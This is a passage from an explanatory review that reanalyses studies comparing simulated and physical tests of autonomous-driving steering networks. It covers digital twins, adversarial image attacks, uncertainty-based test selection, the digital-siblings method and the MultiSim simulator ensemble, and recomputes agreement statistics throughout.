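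Those labels are misleading. "Real only" covers every setting where the physical car did worse than the simulated one, even if both left the track and the physical car did so just one sector earlier. The 27% may therefore include settings that also failed in simulation.

Combining two of the paper's tables gives the pass/fail results. One lists the total passes in each environment, and the other lists the physical car's outcome for each setting that passed in simulation. DAVE-2 passed 37 settings in simulation. On the car, it passed 21 of these and failed 16, 12 of them without recovery. It passed 29 settings on the car altogether, so it must have failed the other 8 in simulation. It failed the remaining 50 settings in both.

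| DAVE-2, 95 corruption settings | Fails on the physical car | Passes on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 50 | 8 |
| **Passes in simulation** | 16 | 21 |

The source tables differ by one run (the other table counts 38 simulated passes for DAVE-2), so each number here could be off by one.

The pass-or-fail result was the same in both environments in 71 of the 95 settings, or 75%. Stocco and colleagues do not correct for chance, but Cohen's kappa, which does, works out at about 0.45 (between 0.43 and 0.47, depending on where one uncertain run is placed). The simulator was therefore clearly informative about DAVE-2, but far from reliable. The physical car failed in 69% of all settings and in 86% of those where the simulated car failed. It also failed in 43% of those where the simulated car passed, so an engineer who trusted the simulated passes would often have been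 wrong.

DAVE-2 was also the worst case of the three designs. The same calculation gives a kappa of roughly 0.7 for Chauffeur and 0.8 for Epoch, although the tables match less well for Chauffeur, differing by two runs.

| Severity score | Settings | Same verdict in both (approx.) | Different verdict (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 | 165 | 0 |
| Worse on the physical car | 76 | 51 | 25 |
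| Worse in simulation | 44 | 26 | 18 |
| **All** | **285** | **242 (85%)** | **43 (15%)** |

About 85% of the verdicts agreed, compared with 58% of the severity scores. Kappa for the three designs together is about 0.6. About 25 settings (9%) failed only on the car, not the 27% that the slides' label suggests. The digital twin did better than the headline figure implies at showing whether a corruption makes the car leave the track. The 58% figure is more relevant for judging where the car leaves the track or whether it recovers.

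All of these figures include variation between runs. The researchers ran each setting once per environment, and dropout made the steering commands slightly random even for identical images. The physical car adds its own variation, for example from its battery. They recharged it whenever it fell below 11.8 volts, because the car drove worse below that level. The undisturbed laps were consistent, with no detectable difference between the first 25 and the last 25. But a car that can barely stay in its lane with corrupted images may vary much more between runs, and without a second run on the same track, there is no baseline for the 85%.

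### An attack that worked better in simulation

The adversarial settings showed the opposite pattern. Severity was equal in simulation and on the physical car in 20 of the 36 settings, and worse in simulation in the other 16.

| | Failures in simulation, out of 12 | Failures on the physical car, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 | 12 |
| Chauffeur | 8 | 0 |
| Epoch | 12 | 10 |

Of the 32 simulated failures, 22 also occurred on the physical car and 10 were false alarms. Eight of those false alarms came from Chauffeur, which completed every lap on the real track. DAVE-2, the design most robust to corruptions, never completed a lap under attack in either environment.

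Stocco and colleagues think that variation and noise in real images weaken the attack, while the simulator's cleaner images are easier to exploit. They infer that adversarial attacks can be tested in simulation alone, since no attack did more damage on the real track than in the simulator.

That conclusion goes too far. A failure can be missed only if the test passes in simulation, and only four tests did, all with Chauffeur. Even if half of all such tests failed on the car, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four passed. The severity scores couldn't reveal much either, because most simulated runs already scored at or near the maximum. For DAVE-2, every score was 15 in both environments, so the scores could not have been worse on the real track.

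It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the images. The attack learns its pattern from the training images of the network it targets, and each environment had its own network, so the physical and simulated versions of Chauffeur were attacked with different patterns. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a pattern found in simulation is used against a physical car.

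### Sources of difference besides the simulator

The separate training affects the corruption results too. Two networks with the same design can respond differently to a foggy image even if they learned from the same recordings, because training starts from random weights. Here the recordings also differed. On the real track, a human driver may have taken the bends a little wider or corrected more often, and the networks trained on those recordings would have learned those habits.

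To measure how much this matters, the researchers could have trained a second set of networks on another 30 simulated laps as a control and compared the two simulated sets. If the verdicts of two simulated DAVE-2s also agreed only 75% of the time, the digital twin would not be the cause of the disagreements. They could also have trained one network on images from both environments and used it in both. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly recommend that, where possible, studies in the field use the same driving system in simulated and physical runs, with corresponding scenarios and consistent criteria for failure.

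The experiment is also limited to one road. All 642 runs took place on the same 11-metre track or its digital copy, which the networks had already learned to drive, so a network that failed did so on a familiar track because its images were corrupted. Sorokin and colleagues test whether a network can handle a road with an unfamiliar shape. Sharp bends put more demand on tyre grip, steering range and speed, which this experiment hardly varied. The 85% agreement under image corruptions is therefore weak evidence about whether a failure on a newly generated road would recur on a physical car.

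The conditions that the experiment varied were also easy to reproduce exactly. The same code produced the fog in both environments, so the fog did not differ between them. Real fog scatters light differently at different distances, and a real change in brightness may cause the camera to adjust its exposure. Both effects would probably add disagreements between the environments that this study could not detect.

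### Using uncertainty to choose physical tests

Physical tests are slow, so it would help to know which settings that pass in the simulator are likely to fail on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues tried to predict this from measurements taken in the simulator. Of the 86 settings that passed in the simulator, 61 also passed on the physical car and 25 failed.

Their rule was to run a setting on the car only if the network's average uncertainty in simulation was above the median. They used a separate median for each design.

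| | Run on the physical car | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the physical car | 21 | 40 |
| Left the track and recovered | 4 | 0 |
| Left the track and did not recover | 17 | 4 |
| **Total** | **42** | **44** |

The rule skipped 44 of the 86 physical tests (51%), as expected, because cutting a set of tests at its median always removes about half. The more useful result is that only 9% of the skipped tests failed on the car, compared with half of the selected tests. The selected tests included 21 of the 25 failures, whereas 42 tests picked at random would have included about 12.

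The paper describes the downside as 5% missed severe failures, which is 4 out of all 86 tests. Those 4 are 19% of the 21 severe failures, and 19% is the better number for anyone worried about overlooking one.

The paper overstates the time saved. It reports about 13 hours, based on five minutes per physical test, but 44 tests at five minutes each take 220 minutes, or 3.7 hours. The reported savings for the three designs are 4.28, 4.17 and 4.39 hours, which match each design's percentage saved applied to 100 five-minute tests. The designs had only 37, 30 and 19 tests to choose from.

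Uncertainty worked for this purpose even though its values did not match between the two environments. The rule works as long as the simulated values rank the tests correctly, even if every value is higher on the real track. XTE in simulation was ineffective, which is surprising because one might expect the runs that came closest to the edge in simulation to go over it on the car.

Most of the evidence comes from DAVE-2, which accounts for 16 of the 25 missed failures. Epoch had only one. Stocco and colleagues also evaluated the rule on the same runs they used to calculate the medians, and didn't try it on a second track or a new set of corruptions. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues ask for this kind of check, with adaptive test selection compared with random selection under a fixed budget and on independent data.

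A newer method applies a similar idea to choosing between simulators. According to Stocco's slides, *SimFusion* (2026) uses a simple simulator that needs little compute and a more detailed one that needs more. It first trains a predictor on scenarios run in both simulators to estimate how likely their results are to agree. During testing, it accepts the simple simulator's result if the predictor predicts agreement with high confidence, and otherwise runs the detailed one. Unlike the median rule, this method requires paired runs in advance, but its predictor is trained directly on agreement instead of relying on the steering network's uncertainty.

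Selecting among simulated passes can find only missed failures, not false alarms, which made up 8 of DAVE-2's 58 corruption failures in simulation. To reduce both, Stocco and colleagues suggest running each test in several digital twins with different weaknesses, so that one simulator can compensate for another's errors.

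## Combining two simulators to predict a third: digital siblings

Few engineers who test steering networks have a digital twin. A twin is expensive and can take up to five years to build, and manufacturers that own one tend not to share it. The smaller companies that do much of the industry's testing rely on general-purpose simulators, which don't replicate any particular vehicle. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested whether two general-purpose simulators, which they call digital siblings, together predict a digital twin's test results better than either does alone.

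The siblings were BeamNG and Udacity, which the researchers chose partly because BeamNG has soft-body physics and Udacity has rigid-body physics. The Donkey simulator was the digital twin and the reference platform. The researchers used it only to check the siblings' predictions afterwards, not to generate roads. The study did not use a physical car.

### One network for three simulators

Biagiola and colleagues trained one network on images from all three simulators and then had it drive in each, so different training can't explain why it fails on a road in one simulator but not in another. Stocco and colleagues, by contrast, had trained separate networks for the simulated and the physical Donkey Car.

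An autopilot, a conventional controller that knows the car's exact position, drove the car to produce the training data. At each step it computed

steering = K_P × XTE + K_D × (change in XTE) + K_I × (sum of XTE so far)

where the three K values are constants. The first term steers the car back towards the centre of the lane, the second damps the correction so that the car doesn't swing past it, and the third removes a small offset that persists. A separate rule set the throttle:

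throttle = 1 − steering² − (speed/K)²

The car therefore slows down in bends. Above the maximum speed of 30 km/h, K switches to a lower value, which slows the car much more. The same rule controlled the speed when the network drove, so the network only had to steer. But the same throttle value may accelerate the car differently in different physics engines.

The autopilot drove 25 random roads in both directions in each simulator without failing. This produced about 70,000 images, split equally among the three simulators. The researchers also made the scenes look alike, with white edge lines, a yellow centre line and a green plane for grass, and ran every simulator at 20 images per second. This removed much of the difference between the simulators' images before the experiment began.

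The researchers used the three designs from the physical Donkey Car study. DAVE-2 had 2.8 million parameters here, about eleven times as many as NVIDIA's original, while Chauffeur had 100,000 and Epoch 26 million. They trained one version of each design on plain simulated images and a second on pseudo-real images. To produce the pseudo-real images, they trained a separate CycleGAN for each simulator, using pictures from the physical car's indoor track as the target. When the second version drove, the CycleGAN translated every image before the network received it.

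As a preliminary check, the researchers had each network drive 25 new random roads in the Donkey simulator and measured its mean squared steering error on images that the autopilot had recorded.

| | Steering error, plain images | Roads completed, plain images | Steering error, pseudo-real images | Roads completed, pseudo-real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 0.08 | 21 of 25 | 0.07 | 24 of 25 |
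| Chauffeur | 0.07 | 18 of 25 | 0.07 | 23 of 25 |
| Epoch | 0.09 | 13 of 25 | 0.07 | 24 of 25 |

The steering errors are almost the same for all six networks, but the number of completed roads ranges from 13 to 24. The two versions of Chauffeur have the same steering error after rounding, but one completes five more roads than the other, perhaps because the average error can be small even when a network gives a few bad commands in a sharp bend.

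### Generating roads with a feature map

A search for failures can return the same failure many times, on roads that differ by only a few degrees. Biagiola and colleagues dealt with this by sorting roads into a feature map, a grid with the number of turns on one axis and the maximum curvature on the other. A road with three turns and a maximum curvature of 0.25 (a radius of 4 metres) belongs in cell (3, 0.25).

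The search method, MapElites, tries to fill as many cells as possible with difficult roads. It works as follows:

1. Generate 20 random roads and let the network drive each one.
2. Score each road by how close the car came to leaving its lane. The score is highest for a car that stays in the centre and negative for one that leaves the lane.
3. Put each road in its cell.
4. Pick a road, move some of its control points, and let the network drive the new version.
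5. Put the new road in its own cell. If another road is already there, keep the one with the lower score, but never replace a road that has already failed.

The last two steps ran 150 times for the networks trained on plain images and 100 times for the others. The researchers searched separately in BeamNG and Udacity, five times for each network, and then combined the five maps from each simulator. They report 10,260 generated tests in total. (The settings imply 8,700, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

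For each cell, the researchers calculated a failure probability by dividing the number of roads that failed by the total number of roads in the cell. This doesn't measure flakiness, which is how often the network would fail if it drove the same road repeatedly. It also doesn't measure the chance that a typical road with those features fails, because the search favours the worst roads it can find.

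### Migration, union and the product rule

At this point the BeamNG and Udacity maps contain different roads, so a difference between them could come from the roads or from the simulators. To remove this ambiguity, the researchers ran every road from each map in the other simulator, a step called migration. They then took the union of the results, which gave each simulator a map with the same roads in the same cells.

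Here is an invented cell with ten roads.

| | Failed in BeamNG | Failed in Udacity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 roads found with BeamNG | 3 | 1 |
| 6 roads found with Udacity | 2 | 5 |
| **All 10 roads** | **5** | **6** |
| **Failure probability** | **0.5** | **0.6** |

The last step merges the two maps by multiplying their failure probabilities, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for this cell. The product is high only if both probabilities are high, and it is zero if either simulator has no failures in the cell. Biagiola and colleagues chose this rule to prioritize failures that occur in both siblings, because physical testing is expensive and a tester can follow up only a few predictions.

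The product isn't the share of roads that fail in both simulators. In the invented cell, between one and three of the ten roads must have failed in both, so that share could be as low as 0.1. The researchers had each road's result in both simulators, so they could have counted the joint failures directly. When Sorokin and colleagues later reimplemented the method, they treated a road as failing only if it failed in both.

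The product also tends to be too low as an estimate of the failure probability in the twin. If half the roads in a cell fail in each of BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, the product is 0.25, although the twin's failure rate is 0.5. Adding a third sibling with the same failure rate would lower the product to 0.125. The product works better as a score for ranking cells by suspected failure risk.

To check the predictions, the researchers ran every road in the merged map in the Donkey simulator, including those that had caused no failure in the siblings. The results can therefore show missed failures as well as false alarms. They will still undercount missed failures, because the researchers did not run a search in Donkey, so a road that is difficult only there could enter the map only by chance.

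### Two cells from the map

Biagiola and colleagues illustrate the method with two cells from the map for DAVE-2 with plain images.

| | BeamNG | Udacity | Product | Donkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn, maximum curvature 0.23 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 turns, maximum curvature 0.25 | 0 | above 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first cell, the network failed on every road in both siblings, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. The researchers count this as a correct prediction because the network also failed in Donkey. But it failed on only half of the roads there, so predicting a failure for every road in the cell would have been wrong half the time, even though the siblings agreed completely.

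A curvature of 0.23 means a radius of about 4.3 metres, which is close to the tightest turn an ordinary car can make, so it is not surprising that both simulated cars failed. A failure on such a road may come from the car's steering limit or speed as much as from the network's commands. An engineer would want to rule out the steering limit and speed before retraining the network.

In the second cell, some roads failed in Udacity but none failed in BeamNG. No road in the cell failed in Donkey either, so Udacity's failures were false alarms, and multiplying by BeamNG's zero cancels them. The pair therefore did better than Udacity alone, but no better than BeamNG alone.

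The same rule would have missed a real failure if the car had failed on the second cell's roads in Donkey, because multiplying Udacity's result by BeamNG's zero would still have given zero. Whether the rule helps on balance depends on how often the simulator that reports a failure is right when the two disagree.

### Matching the steering errors

Before comparing verdicts, the researchers compared steering errors, the differences between the network's commands and the autopilot's, on about 26,000 recorded images. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between two cumulative distribution curves, to measure how far each simulator's error distribution was from Donkey's. If every error were 0.10 in one simulator and 0.13 in another, the distance would be 0.03.

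| | BeamNG | Udacity | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, plain images | 0.047 | **0.026** | 0.038 |
| Chauffeur, plain images | 0.040 | 0.026 | **0.012** |
| Epoch, plain images | 0.060 | **0.016** | 0.027 |
| DAVE-2, pseudo-real images | 0.033 | 0.022 | **0.010** |
| Chauffeur, pseudo-real images | 0.046 | 0.021 | **0.018** |
| Epoch, pseudo-real images | 0.034 | 0.023 | **0.010** |

The pair was closest to Donkey for four of the six networks, and Udacity alone was closest for the other two. (The paper's summary gives five of six for the pair.) With pseudo-real images, DAVE-2's errors were smaller in BeamNG than in Donkey and larger in Udacity, so combining the two gave a result close to Donkey's. These simulators happened to offset each other, but an engineer without a digital twin could not know whether another pair would. If both had underestimated the errors, the combination would have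 done so too.

### Predicting the failures

In their main test, Biagiola and colleagues used two measures to check whether the siblings' failure probabilities predicted Donkey's. One of them, Pearson's correlation, measures how closely the values in two maps rise and fall together, cell by cell. A value of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relationship.

The other measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which treats a cell as failing if at least one of its roads failed in Donkey. An engineer could flag every cell whose predicted score is above some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged cells that fail in Donkey, and recall is the share of Donkey's failing cells that the engineer flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the area under the curve summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores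 1. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of cells that fail, which was very roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on average in this study.

| | BeamNG | Udacity | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with Donkey** | | | |
| DAVE-2, plain images | 0.650 | 0.583 | **0.710** |
| Chauffeur, plain images | **0.733** | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch, plain images | 0.561 | 0.428 | **0.571** |
| DAVE-2, pseudo-real images | 0.391 | 0.377 | **0.457** |
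| Chauffeur, pseudo-real images | 0.417 | 0.337 | **0.422** |
| Epoch, pseudo-real images | 0.469 | **0.521** | 0.450 |
| **Area under the precision-recall curve** | | | |
| DAVE-2, plain images | 0.654 | 0.512 | **0.684** |
| Chauffeur, plain images | **0.774** | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, plain images | 0.599 | 0.604 | **0.622** |
| DAVE-2, pseudo-real images | **0.403** | 0.306 | 0.398 |
| Chauffeur, pseudo-real images | 0.481 | 0.300 | **0.496** |
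| Epoch, pseudo-real images | 0.586 | 0.565 | **0.641** |

The pair beat both single simulators for four of the six networks on each measure, but for only three on both measures. For Epoch with pseudo-real images, the pair had the highest precision-recall score but a lower correlation than either sibling.

Some of these wins are tiny. The pair's advantage in correlation over the better sibling is 0.005 for Chauffeur with pseudo-real images and 0.010 for Epoch with plain ones. Biagiola and colleagues test whether each correlation differs from zero, which all of them do, but not whether the pair's correlation differs from BeamNG's. The maps are also small. One of the study's correlations, 0.260, has a p-value of 0.025, which implies about 75 cells. With that many cells, a correlation of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.07, so even DAVE-2's rise from 0.650 to 0.710 could plausibly be chance.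 (Both figures come from the same cells, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this suggests.)

Averaged over the six networks, the correlation is 0.55 for the pair, 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity, and the precision-recall scores are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50. The pair therefore did only slightly better than BeamNG alone, but considerably better than Udacity alone. The best argument for the method is probably that it protects engineers from picking the worse simulator. They can't tell which one is worse without a digital twin, and the pair usually scored near or above the better one.

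BeamNG usually predicted Donkey's failures better than Udacity did, even though Udacity and Donkey share the Unity engine and rigid-body physics. Details of the simulated car, such as how far its wheels turn, may matter more than a shared engine.

### Closer images, weaker predictions

For all three designs, the pair's failures correlated less with Donkey's when the images were pseudo-real than when they were plain. For DAVE-2, the correlation fell from 0.710 to 0.457, even though the distance between its steering errors in the pair and in Donkey shrank from 0.038 to 0.010. Epoch's steering errors also matched better with pseudo-real images, while its failures correlated less. An engineer who judged the siblings by steering errors would therefore have chosen the pseudo-real version for these two designs, although the plain version was better for predicting failures.

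The study doesn't establish why. The pseudo-real networks completed more of the random roads in Donkey, so their maps may have contained fewer failures, and a correlation is harder to detect when most cells are zero. Their searches were also a third shorter. Translation could also have made the driving less predictable, for example by blurring a lane line in some images but not others.

### Using near misses as well

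A failure probability doesn't reflect how badly the car drove on roads where it didn't fail. Biagiola and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using each run's largest XTE, averaged over the roads in a cell and rescaled to between 0 and 1. They merged the siblings by taking the smaller of the two values in each cell. As with the product, a cell gets a high value only if the car strayed far in both simulators. They then compared these values with the failure probabilities in Donkey.

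| | BeamNG | Udacity | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with Donkey's failures** | | | |
| DAVE-2, plain images | **0.621** | 0.429 | 0.553 |
| Chauffeur, plain images | **0.798** | 0.625 | 0.792 |
| Epoch, plain images | **0.511** | 0.355 | 0.491 |
| DAVE-2, pseudo-real images | **0.396** | 0.287 | 0.379 |
| Chauffeur, pseudo-real images | **0.399** | 0.260 | 0.382 |
| Epoch, pseudo-real images | **0.554** | 0.389 | 0.529 |
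| **Area under the precision-recall curve** | | | |
| DAVE-2, plain images | **0.659** | 0.496 | **0.659** |
| Chauffeur, plain images | **0.940** | 0.791 | **0.940** |
| Epoch, plain images | 0.592 | 0.541 | **0.594** |
| DAVE-2, pseudo-real images | 0.513 | 0.351 | **0.626** |
| Chauffeur, pseudo-real images | **0.460** | 0.359 | **0.460** |
| Epoch, pseudo-real images | 0.608 | **0.715** | 0.651 |

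BeamNG alone had the highest correlation for all six networks. On the precision-recall measure, the pair beat both individual siblings for only two networks, one of them by 0.002, and tied with BeamNG for three. The paper describes this as equalling or beating the better sibling in five cases out of six, which is accurate but makes adding the second simulator look more useful than it was.

The ties probably occur because the car strays further in Udacity than in BeamNG in nearly every cell. The smaller value would then nearly always be BeamNG's, making the merged map almost a copy of the BeamNG map. Biagiola and colleagues note that the merged and BeamNG maps look alike for DAVE-2 with pseudo-real images. For example, on roads with four turns and a maximum curvature of 0.24, only Udacity reported failures. Taking the smaller value removed these false alarms, but using BeamNG alone would have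 given the same result.

These results also suggest that recording how far the car strays in one good simulator can be at least as useful as adding a second simulator and recording only passes and failures. In this experiment, BeamNG's largest XTE had a mean precision-recall score of 0.63 over the six networks, compared with 0.60 for the product of the pair's failure probabilities. The comparison slightly favors BeamNG, because its map included roads that the search had found in Udacity. An engineer would also have to know beforehand which simulator to rely on.

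### How much agreement proves

The reasoning behind digital siblings is that a failure that occurs in two simulators is more likely to be real than a failure that occurs in only one. How much more likely depends on how often each simulator is wrong and on whether the two are wrong about the same roads.

In a hypothetical set of 100 roads, 20 fail on the reference platform. Each simulator detects 80% of these real failures and raises a false alarm on 20% of the roads that pass. One simulator alone then reports 16 real failures and 16 false alarms, so a reported failure has a 50% chance of being real.

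Suppose the second simulator's errors are independent of the first's. Both simulators detect a real failure with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which gives 12.8 of the 20. Both raise a false alarm with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which gives 3.2 of the 80. A failure in both simulators is therefore real 12.8 times out of 16, or 80% of the time. But the share of real failures missed rises from 20% to 36%, because both simulators must now detect a failure for it to count.

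Doctors face the same problem when they combine two diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the AND rule, since a patient counts as positive only if both tests are positive. This rule usually makes a positive result more trustworthy and a negative result less so. The review also describes the OR rule, under which one positive test is enough. With the invented simulators, the OR rule would miss only 4% of real failures, but only 40% of the roads it flagged would cause real failures. An engineer with one day on a test track might prefer the AND rule, but one deciding whether a network is safe to deploy should probably worry more about missed failures.

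The AND rule also groups together roads that ought to stay apart. The following figures assume independent errors.

| Result in the two simulators | Number of roads | Real failures among them | Chance of a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 16 | 12.8 | 80% |
| One fails and one passes | 32 | 6.4 | 20% |
| Both pass | 52 | 0.8 | 1.5% |

A road on which the simulators disagree is about 13 times as likely to be a real failure as one that passes in both. But the product rule gives a cell a score of zero whenever one simulator has no failures in it, whether or not the other does. It would be better to list the disagreements separately and check them on another platform when there is time.

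### When simulators make the same mistakes

All of this changes if the two simulators tend to be wrong about the same roads. Let d be each simulator's detection rate, f its false alarm rate and ρ the correlation between the two simulators' results, measured separately among roads that really fail and roads that really pass. The probability that both simulators predict a failure is d² + ρd(1 − d) for a road that really fails and f² + ρf(1 − f) for one that really passes. The results below use the same invented rates as before and the same ρ in both groups.

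| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that a joint failure is real | Real failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 28% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |

With a correlation of 1, the second simulator always gives the same result as the first and adds no information. The correlation has to be measured within each group, since two good simulators will agree on many roads because some roads are hard and others are easy. Testers want that kind of agreement, and only shared errors make the second simulator less useful.

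In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the majority's answer is used. Software engineers once hoped that programs written this way would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss it. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

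The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 joint failures, about a tenth of the number observed. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

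Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because all those Knight and Leveson examined involved versions from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the program used. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been most difficult.

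Two simulators' errors can be correlated simply because both make more errors on the same difficult roads. Suppose the invented simulators each raise false alarms on 40% of sharply curved roads and on no gentle ones, and that the passing roads are split equally between the two kinds. Each simulator's overall false alarm rate is still 20%. But the chance that both raise a false alarm is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%, not 4%, even though their errors on any given road are independent. If their detections of real failures remain independent, the chance that a joint failure is real drops from 80% to 67%.

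The experiment is only an analogy for driving simulators. Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one small application and doesn't mean that multiple versions are useless. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability to some degree, but no agreement on how much. A second simulator probably also helps to some degree, but multiplying the simulators' error rates assumes that their errors are independent, which needs to be checked first.

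Digital siblings can easily share errors, because BeamNG and Udacity received the same road points, the same style of scenery and the same throttle rule, and the same network drove in both. If the network cuts a corner because of how the painted lines look in both simulators, it will fail in both, and differences between their physics engines won't reveal the problem. The simulators' false alarms may also cluster on very sharp bends, as in the invented example.

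Biagiola and colleagues had the data to measure this. They ran the same roads in all three simulators, so they could have taken the roads that passed in Donkey and counted how many failed in BeamNG, in Udacity and in both. They report only results for whole cells, which can't separate shared errors from shared difficulty. When Sorokin and colleagues later searched for DAVE-2 failures in BeamNG and Udacity jointly, only about 55% of those they re-checked recurred consistently in Donkey, no better than the rate for BeamNG alone.

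### A simulator as the reference

In the study, a "real" failure means a failure in the Donkey simulator. Biagiola and colleagues treat that simulator as a stand-in for the physical Donkey Car, and conclude that digital siblings might predict the car's failures more reliably than a single simulator. But they tested only how well the siblings predict failures in the Donkey simulator.

The digital siblings study relies on Stocco and colleagues' finding that steering commands matched between the digital twin and the physical car. But cross-track error (XTE), which determines whether a car has left its lane, did not match in that experiment. The evidence for the twin's fidelity therefore excludes the measure that matters most for a pass or fail verdict.

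The driving was also very different in the two studies. The earlier comparison used a single indoor track at up to 5 km/h, while the simulated car in the digital siblings study kept to the right-hand lane of hundreds of generated roads, with a speed limit of 30 km/h.

Even if the siblings predict the twin well and the twin predicts the physical car well, the siblings may not predict the car well. For DAVE-2 with plain images, the siblings' failure probabilities had a correlation of 0.71 with those of the twin, the Donkey simulator. If Donkey's also had a correlation of 0.71 with the car's, the correlation between the siblings and the car could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1. The lower limit is 2r² − 1, where r is the correlation in each of the two links. The siblings could therefore be excellent predictors of the car or almost useless, and only running the same roads on the car would show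 which.

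## Searching for failures in several simulators at once: MultiSim

The digital siblings method runs a separate search in each of two simulators and compares the simulators only afterwards. Each search can therefore spend hours refining roads that fail only in its own simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, which compares the simulators during the search. It runs every new road in two simulators and uses both results to decide which roads to develop further.

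MultiSim aims to find simulator-agnostic failures, which are tests that fail in every simulator on which they are tried. Sorokin and colleagues call these "valid" and assume that a failure in all three of their simulators indicates a true defect in the steering network. That is a strong assumption, because a bend too tight for the car would also cause a failure in all three. In their example from one search, a failing cell of the feature map has a curvature of about 0.32, or a radius of about 3 metres. Letting an autopilot drive the failing roads would show which of them a car can follow.

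### How the search works

MultiSim builds on NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that Borg and colleagues used to find near misses with pedestrians. It starts with random roads, lets the network drive each one in both simulators, and scores the road on four quantities:

- the largest XTE in the first simulator (higher is better)
- the largest XTE in the second simulator (higher is better)
- the gap between those two values (smaller is better)
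- the distance from roads the search has already tried (larger is better)

The last quantity compares two roads by their angles and segment lengths, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The search uses it to favor roads that differ from earlier ones, so it doesn't keep returning the same failure.

NSGA-II ranks one road above another only if the first is at least as good on every quantity and better on at least one. The example below compares three invented roads and omits their distance from earlier roads.

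| | Largest XTE in BeamNG | Largest XTE in Donkey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road A | 2.6 m | 2.5 m | 0.1 m |
| Road B | 2.9 m | 0.9 m | 2.0 m |
| Road C | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 0 m |

A tester would want road A, but it doesn't outrank the others. Road B has the highest XTE in BeamNG, and road C, on which the network drives almost perfectly, has the smallest gap. The search can therefore keep all three. MultiSim filters out B and C at the end, when it returns only the roads on which XTE exceeded 2.2 metres in both simulators. It's unclear how much the gap contributes beyond this filter.

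The gap also measures how closely the driving matches, so it can be tiny even when two runs fall on opposite sides of the 2.2-metre limit and get different verdicts.

MultiSim produces new roads by swapping the ends of two existing ones, for example by joining the first three segments of one road to the last two of another. It may then change an angle or a segment length. It also replaces some of the lower-ranked roads with random ones, so that the search keeps exploring.

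### Checking failures in a third simulator

After the search, Sorokin and colleagues sort the roads into a feature map by number of turns and sharpest curvature. One example map holds 412 roads, with failures in 13 of its 48 occupied cells. They pick three failing roads at random from each cell that contains failures and run each road five times in the simulator that the search did not use. A failure is valid only if the network fails all five times. The validity rate is the share of re-checked failures that are valid.

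The repeated runs account for flakiness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible sources in tests of a mobile robot, including the physics engine, event scheduling, image processing and communication delays. Requiring a road to fail all five runs is strict. A road that fails with probability p in the third simulator meets this rule with probability p⁵, which is 59% for a road that fails nine times in ten and 3% for one that fails half the time.

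When a search in a single simulator finds a failure, the researchers rerun it five times in each of the other two simulators, and it must fail all ten runs to be confirmed. A road that fails 90% of the time in each simulator would be confirmed only 35% of the time. Failures found by MultiSim or digital siblings are rerun only five times, in the one remaining simulator.

### Results for DAVE-2

The researchers ran each method ten times for about six hours. The table combines rates from the paper with rates from Stocco's lecture slides. The two rates marked "about" follow from the averages the paper reports.

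| Search for DAVE-2 failures | Simulators used for the check | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|
| MultiSim, BeamNG and Donkey | Udacity | 99% |
| MultiSim, BeamNG and Udacity | Donkey | 55% |
| MultiSim, Udacity and Donkey | BeamNG | about 56% |
| Digital siblings, BeamNG and Donkey | Udacity | 90% |
| BeamNG alone | Donkey and Udacity | 62% |
| Donkey alone | BeamNG and Udacity | 46% |
| Udacity alone | BeamNG and Donkey | about 33% |

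The average is 70% for MultiSim, 65% for digital siblings and 47% for single simulators. MultiSim's results vary widely between simulator pairs, with one pair close to perfect and the other two below BeamNG on its own.

In relative terms, 70% is 49% higher than 47%. The gain is given as 51% in one version of the paper's abstract, and rounding can explain the difference. The gain of 66% in a later version can't come from these averages, because a rate 66% higher than 47% would be 78%. The 66% figure may include the other two networks the researchers tested.

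### How much the filter explains

MultiSim has an advantage in this comparison because its failures have already occurred in two simulators before the check begins. A failure found with BeamNG alone has occurred in only one and still has to recur in two.

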